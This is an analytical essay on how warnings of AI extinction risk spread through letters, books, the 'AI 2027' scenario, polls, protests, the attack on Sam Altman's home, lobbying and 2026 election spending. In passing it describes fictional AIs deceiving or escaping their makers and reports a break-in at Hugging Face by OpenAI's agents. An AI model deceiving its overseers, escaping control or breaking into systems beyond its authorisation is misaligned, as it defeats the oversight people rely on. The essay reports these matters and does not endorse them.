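Besides extinction, the letter's concerns included machines flooding the media with propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, and the development of nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans. The first paper it cited was one on the dangers of large language models that Bender and Gebru had co-written. Both women publicly rejected the letter within days.

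Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The Decoder also lists Bengio, Russell, Marcus and three DeepMind researchers. The group was broad enough to include Marcus, who now blames doomers for the power of AI companies. The total has since reached 31,810. No leading lab paused, and Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, in March.

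Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter. In a Time article that appeared the same day as Kahn's story, he wrote that it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium instead of a six-month pause, with no exception for governments or militaries. He expected that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, every human being and all other life on Earth would die soon afterwards. This argument, which came from LessWrong, reached the White House the next day, when a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary about his prediction and people in the briefing room laughed.

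On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the second letter, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the three executives had signed the March letter. Hinton hadn't either, because he did not want to criticise Google in public while he worked there.

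The May statement did not commit its signatories to anything, so the chief executives could agree that reducing the risk of extinction was a priority without delaying a product. That is probably why they signed it and not the earlier text. It also made a simpler news story, because reporters could write that the people building the technology had warned of extinction, without having to explain training runs.

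The Future of Life Institute returned to specific demands in autumn 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Its early signatories included Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

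### Podcasts and a bestseller

The argument for catastrophe has several steps, and long interviews left more time than the letters did to answer objections to each one. In February 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, and told two visibly shaken hosts that he expected humanity to lose. He appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast at the end of March and on Dwarkesh Patel's soon afterwards. These shows mostly reached people who already followed technology, but some listeners and readers became campaigners. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who says he knew nothing about AI until a few years ago, came across the Time article. He now runs the AI Risk Network and a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the general public.

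Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Much of it is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers. The book mainly calls for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring the specialised chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than the equivalent of eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, because nobody knows how few would be enough to build a superintelligence. They also accept that governments may have to use force to uphold the treaty, as Yudkowsky had written in Time.

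The book tour came after MIRI decided in 2024 to prioritize public communication. On the tour, Soares appeared in media well beyond the technology press. In February 2026, he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley.

### The case of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is the clearest example of a forum-style forecast reaching a vice-president. Five people published it as a website on 3 April 2025. The best known was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this put his OpenAI shares, which were most of his family's wealth, at risk. Journalists could therefore present him as an insider who had risked his family's wealth for his opinions. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott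 Alexander, who rewrote the material in a livelier style. They tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people.

The scenario runs month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a system that programs better than the best humans, and by the end of that year, superintelligence. China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and is only a few months behind. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo suggesting that the newest system is deceiving its makers, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue. The reader can choose between two endings. In the first, the committee continues, and most people are dead by the end of 2030. In the second, it slows down and regains control of the system, but a handful of people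 end up with extraordinary power. Charts beside the text change as the reader scrolls, and separate papers set out the forecasts of computing power, timing and AI goals.

AI 2027 was easy to report because journalists could describe its date and plot without explaining instrumental convergence. Its story format also encouraged readers to mistake a scenario for a firm prediction. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not think this exact sequence was likely. They considered 2027 a plausible year, perhaps the most likely one, but Kokotajlo's median estimate at publication was 2028, and some of his colleagues' estimates were later.

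On publication day, Kevin Roose wrote about the project in The New York Times, and Patel released a long podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. In May, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his New York Times podcast. A video by 80,000 Hours about the scenario later drew millions of views.

Douthat raised the same subject when he interviewed Vice-President JD Vance later in May. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat then asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. His answers are good evidence that the paper reached him, but not that it persuaded him, since he doubted a pause because of the race with China, and the same fear leads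 the committee to disaster in the scenario.

Forecasters have criticized the timing model more than the story. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique of the model on LessWrong. One of its options assumed that the length of task an AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even an endless series of these doublings takes only ten times as long as the first, so the curve reaches infinity within 45 months, whether the AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. A forecast built this way depends heavily on the chosen shape of the curve and much less on how capable today's systems are. The forecasters who built the model accepted some of the criticisms and later released a new one.

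Early in 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. On the measures it could quantify, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028, a year later than the scenario predicted. This is a fairly good result for a forecast that many readers took as science fiction, although the forecasters graded it themselves. The 2025 predictions were also the easier ones, mostly about better products and more spending, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether a superintelligence would deceive its makers.

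### What the polls measure

Pollsters began asking about extinction as soon as it was in the news, and the results depend heavily on whether the question mentions it. In April 2023 YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Some 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and 40% were not very or not at all concerned. A Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,415 American adults, taken from 9 to 15 May, found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed.

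Poll answers look different when people have to compare AI with other threats. In a June 2023 survey of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement and 26% disagreed. But when respondents chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war.

The same gap appeared two years later. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute was campaigning for that position at the time. Also in 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. According to Transformer, existential risk came last among their concerns about AI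 in every demographic group. The survey also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although men dominate the AI safety community.

Both sets of findings can be right. It takes little effort to agree with a pollster that a disaster would be bad, or that somebody should prove a machine safe first. How people rank their worries shows what they are likely to vote or march about. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, claims in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that most people already agree with a pause. Answers to direct questions give that claim some support, but they don't show that many people would act to get a pause.

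The evidence for general hostility to AI is stronger. Transformer cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than that of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) attributes the public's pessimism mainly to more immediate concerns, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

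### Protesters, and the quarrel over whom to persuade

The protests have been small. On a Saturday in March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for a demonstration called Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Michaël Trazzi organised the protest, and the speakers included Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. The protesters asked chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else did too. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a reference to the chips used in AI. Elmore's group has also taken its case to Washington, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she appeared at a recent demonstration on Capitol Hill. Stop AI, a separate group, wants to end advanced AI development.

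The turnout has added to an argument within the movement about whether it should seek crowds. Anton Leicht, a prominent commentator on AI policy, thinks it shouldn't. In his view the AI safety community has two main assets, the credibility of its experts and a vague public preference for regulating AI, and a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He argues that the issues that draw crowds, such as a halt to building data centres or child-safety laws, don't necessarily make good policy. He also expects that a movement that tries to answer everyone's complaints will end up dropping existential risk. Leicht admits that quiet persuasion has a drawback too. He told Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between the small group who think they are insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it.

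Alex McCoy, who works on building left-wing support at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude a kind of anti-politics. He argues that Congress will pass something on AI sooner or later, and that the organised groups that turn up will determine what it contains. Because AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money, he thinks they need allies who have power of their own. The AI safety community worries that a few unaccountable billionaires are building something nobody can check, and McCoy regards the problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as symptoms of this. He says people who care about those symptoms can still believe in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

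Sherman is mainly concerned about extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to approach the subject by "side roads". He would start with parents who worry about what their children do on chatbots and towns that don't want a data centre, and try to make unsafe AI bad for business. He tells campaigners who refuse, "how's it going? You're stuck." Akshyae Singh co-founded an eight-week programme that trains content creators to explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. He thinks the field is slow to try this kind of outreach because its members want proof that a tactic will work before they use it.

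The Seismic ranking supports both sides. If existential risk ranks last among the public's concerns, campaigners who talk about nothing else will keep drawing small crowds, as McCoy and Sherman say. But a broad coalition would have little reason to hold out for its least popular demand when Congress offers a deal, as Leicht fears. Limits on data centres might serve both camps because they would slow the growth of computing power, whereas a law on children's chatbots would do very little about a system that seeks power.

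Sherman's own career shows the risk to credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". The centre said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down once it understood the danger.

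### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in the Russian Hill district of San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

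Federal prosecutors say officers found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part he had titled "Your Last Warning". They say that in it he called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman. He allegedly emailed a version to his former college the same day. In AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), officials say he warned in writing of humanity's "impending extinction". He worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college.

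The San Francisco District Attorney has charged him with two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson and several explosives offences, and alleges that he travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife and a list of targets (*Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). These state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of destroying property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10.

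Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was in a mental health crisis and had no desire to harm anyone. His parents said he had never hurt anybody and that his mental health problems had begun only recently. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout.

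ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now in treatment, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. Moreno-Gama is presumed innocent unless convicted.

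### Whether talk of extinction radicalises

Fortune (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline. That Sunday, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Other users replied that AI executives had also predicted disasters. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side.

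Every prominent group condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI reported that the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that was ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended no events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the suspect had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast on AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024.

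The argument for blaming the rhetoric is that the alleged motive matches it. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone could see attacking them as self-defence. People in the movement have long known this, and in his 2022 post Yudkowsky warned that desperate people talk themselves into harmful schemes. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that recruits people to work on AI risk, rejects the blame but accepts part of the reasoning. He told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing this has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

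The argument for catastrophe does not justify such an attack. If restraint by one company would not stop the race, as Yudkowsky believes, then killing one chief executive would not stop it either, and would discredit the people who are trying to. His proposal to bomb rogue data centres, the passage critics quote most often, was meant for governments enforcing a treaty. He makes that distinction clear, but a person in acute psychosis may not keep it in mind.

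Transformer compares warnings about AI with those about climate change. Scientists and activists have warned of climate catastrophe for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because climate campaigners rarely claim that a handful of companies will kill everyone within a few years. Some of the recent violence had little to do with fears of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and he found a note reading "No data centers" at his door. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton counted at least six threats or harassment cases against local officials over AI policy or data centres in the previous year. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*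 (2026) found no clear trend. Most of the people who cheered online weren't from the AI safety community. Transformer describes Reddit and Instagram users joking about cocktails and offering to pay bail, much as others had celebrated Mangione.

OpenAI staff disagreed in public about how to respond. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that ideas have consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks. According to Local News Matters, Altman wrote that much criticism of the industry came from "sincere concern" and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

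Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that it is not unusual for a movement to produce a radical flank, and that violent outbursts can make its moderates look more credible. PauseAI, by contrast, argues that organised, peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people who act alone have nobody to urge restraint. In its later essay *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI asks members to act in good faith and stay respectful.

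Two episodes offer conflicting evidence on that argument. In November 2025 Stop AI lost contact with a member and feared he might be a danger to himself or others. The group knew of no specific threat but alerted security staff at the leading AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Moreno-Gama, by contrast, asked Stop AI's forum about violence, got a clear answer and went quiet.

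## How the warnings reached governments

When protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, people who shared many of their fears had been working in Senate offices and federal agencies for years. The AI safety community has tried to influence governments by placing staff in government, supplying research and draft laws, helping to found institutions and briefing politicians. Since 2025 it has also spent money on elections.

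Access, agenda and adopted text are separate measures of how much the warnings influenced governments. Access means a job, a meeting or an invitation to testify. The agenda is what officials spend their time on, such as hearings, speeches and bills under discussion. Adopted text is what a government puts into force, whether a law, an order or the remit of a new agency. People can have access for years without affecting the agenda, and most bills on the agenda never pass. Even adopted text is weak evidence of influence by itself, because officials might have written the same thing anyway. The best evidence would be wording copied from an adviser's draft into a final document, or an official's account of having changed their mind. Such evidence is rare, and in AI policy several groups have usually been asking for similar things at once.

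### Fellows in Congress

The best-documented case of placing staff is the fellowship programme of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. By October 2023 more than a dozen were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three main lieutenants on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

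Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a supposedly independent foundation.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that neither it nor its funders were acting for financial gain. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though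 it also said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview.

This is good evidence of access, but it falls well short of supporting the headline's "took over". Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the 2022 semiconductor law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, which Congress never passed. Supporters and critics of the programme agreed that offices also took the fellows because very few congressional staff understand the technology, so a free expert is welcome whatever their views. Five leading AI companies took advantage of the same shortage when they supplied about 35% of the money for a new AI fellowship at the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

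The programme may matter more in the long term. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic evaluation for donors, says every fellow who finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service.

### Research, testimony and draft bills

Think tanks were another route to the same offices. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND, one of Washington's best-known research organisations, more than $15 million to study AI and biological risks. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document was not yet final and that funders do not influence RAND's analysis.

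In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing. The timing suggests that Alstott's draft may have shaped it, but the senators may simply have liked an idea that many people were proposing. Sam Altman, for example, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in a widely reported hearing in May. Licensing got onto the agenda but went no further.

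Alstott also testified to a Senate panel that September. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already frightened. In April 2024, Romney and three other senators published a framework for federal oversight of the most powerful models, and in December he helped introduce a bill based on it. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

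RAND has a stronger claim to have influenced the wording of adopted policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Among many other things, it required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results, which is close to what the AI safety community wanted.

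Still, Matheny was describing his own organisation's success to his own staff, and "informed" could describe a large or small influence. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that the order combines several groups' ideas of safety, from civil rights and disruption at work to biological weapons and foreign access to powerful models. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a concept that lets groups work together without agreeing on its definition. Fiction was also an influence. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about.

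Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The reporting rule had lasted less than 15 months.

The AI safety community's link to legislation is much clearer in California. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on AI models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang contrasts the bill with the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights, which treated safety mainly as preventing harms such as discrimination in ordinary use. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder Wiener bill, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans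 and report serious incidents but drops SB 1047's requirement that they be able to shut a model down.

### Bletchley Park and the British institute

The warnings had their clearest institutional success in Britain. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When they signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI a few days later, he said the government was looking at it very carefully. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just written a newspaper essay against the race to "God-like AI", became chair of a new government taskforce with £100 million to spend. Politico judged that by October researchers with ties to effective altruism and a focus on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

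On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The United States announced its own institute during the summit.

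The warnings reached the summit's agenda and helped to produce a working institution, but the declaration was not binding and did not mention extinction. Sunak also had ordinary political reasons for holding the summit. He had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, an attractive role for a country that had left the European Union and was looking for investment. The American delegation did not fully accept the summit's priorities. In a speech in London, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's focus on extinction and technical fixes.

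In February 2025 a Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The new name probably suited an American administration that disliked talk of "safety". The government dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work but kept chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the control of advanced AI. The change was therefore less of a retreat from the warnings than it looks, and people who worry about catastrophe lost less from it than the AI ethics community did. They still had no law, though. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the time it renamed the institute.

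### Briefings, and a Congress that did not act

Meetings with politicians are easy to arrange, but few leave a public record. One of the better-known examples is Yudkowsky and Soares's meeting with Bernie Sanders at MIRI in February 2026. Transformer says Sanders got there before other politicians because he has long campaigned against unaccountable billionaires. In December 2025, two months before the meeting, he had already called for a national halt to building data centres, so the meeting at most gave him another reason for that position.

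In September 2026, Hinton briefed members of Congress, and on 23 September, the Associated Press reported, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. The Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China, the two countries leading the AI race, can each veto its resolutions. The briefings show that warnings of catastrophe had risen about as high on the agenda as they could.

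The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, a former U.S. attorney. According to Mint, he is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" to America. The briefings may have prompted this, but so may the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer, which would have worried the president's advisers even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

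The warnings failed most clearly in Congress. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Republican-led Congress concentrated on promoting AI and declined to pass legislation restricting it. By then lawmakers had received years of testimony and research and taken on fellows, and had also heard the warnings of 2026. Their refusal had causes that better briefings would not have removed, including the belief that regulation would help China and the president's repeated dismissal of mandatory rules. Transformer, which is sympathetic to the movement, concluded in the spring that relying on a handful of well-connected experts to regulate the industry behind closed doors was "not working".

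The administration could act quickly when it saw a threat to national security. Freedom Bunker, a partisan news site, reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it took the models offline for everyone, and access came back about three weeks later. The shutdown closely resembled the switch-off that safety campaigners want governments to be able to impose, but the stated reason was foreign access, and the campaigners' warnings may have had little to do with it.

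### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides have also spent heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs. These American political committees can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports tighter regulation. Each network has one committee that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

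Neither Leading the Future nor Public First depends on small donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built from official filings, puts that network's receipts at $80.8 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. On the companion page, *Public First*, the largest group of named donors is Anthropic's staff, who gave about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

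Named donors account for only a small part of Public First's money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that its Democratic committee had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three-quarters of it from Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls this ironic, since Public First Action campaigns for AI companies to be more open. The non-profit claimed in June to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* puts Anthropic's announced gifts to it at $40 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. This condition has limited force, because a gift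 that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

The two sides spent similar amounts, and which one spent more depends on the count. The table takes its filing data from Citation Needed and its post-election totals and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
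| Filed spending for or against candidates | $37.3 million in 50 races (to late November) | $23.3 million in 14 races (to late October) |
| Total spending reported after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Filed spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million in favour |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

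Public First's filed figures stop before the last two weeks of the campaign. They also cover only direct spending on candidates, so they probably leave out some of what the group counts, such as the $3 million it passed to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's run for Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that transfer.

Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, including $21.3 million to support or oppose him. He lost in June, although the side that supported him spent much more. Leading the Future's win hurt its fundraising. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Transformer reports that the network's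 main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March and only about $76 million by mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future's 85% success rate reflects its choice of candidates more than its power over voters, because many of them were running in safe seats. Late in October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone on contested general-election races. Money spent on a sure winner may buy access later, but it doesn't reliably buy agreement. The network spent more than $1 million on Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who now advocates federal guardrails for AI. It also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who endorsed the state regulations its funders oppose.

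The advertisements often had little to do with AI. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A vote for either man is therefore not evidence of what the voter thought about superintelligence.

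When the industry's side did enter a close race, it could lose badly. Groups in or near the network spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes a national wave towards the Democrats, which is the obvious explanation. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. But her count combines the two industries, and the largest crypto group alone spent $166 million, far more than either AI network.

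Blocking a law is also much easier than passing one. A federal bill needs both chambers and the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters after the election. A group that wants no new restrictions succeeds when nothing passes, which leaves no adopted text to trace. The lack of a federal AI law is therefore equally consistent with the industry's money having worked and with a Republican majority that would have refused to pass one anyway.

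### The bills for 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*) and will take control in January, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would require independent experts to test leading AI models against safety standards, and another to clarify when companies are liable for what their systems do. Schumer, who expects to be majority leader again, lists protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres among his priorities. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI developers. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling for a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum".

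The AI safety community has wanted independent testing for years, and its ideas are now on the agenda. But voters gave Democrats this chance for more ordinary reasons. Edwards lists electricity bills, water use and noise among residents' complaints about data centres, which featured in 41 ballot measures across ten states. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but that covers worries about jobs and hacking as well as extinction. Politicians could also use the extinction warnings to support an older complaint about the rich. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their own products could end humanity.

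Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. But Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could put AI rules into bills Congress must pass every year, and that a crisis might build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

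## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them

Anthropic's staff are the largest group of named donors to Public First, which campaigns for stricter AI laws that would apply to Anthropic before almost any other company. Few businesses fund campaigns for tighter rules on themselves, so critics look for a hidden motive. Some think warnings of catastrophe are advertising, and others think they help large AI companies obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. People often make both accusations at once, but the two rest on different premises and imply different behaviour.

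### Danger as advertising

The hype argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who says a product might end humanity is also saying that it is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors, customers and recruits want powerful AI.
3. A company therefore gains by issuing such warnings, as long as they don't scare off buyers.
4. So an AI company's warnings are marketing, and nobody should treat them as evidence of danger.

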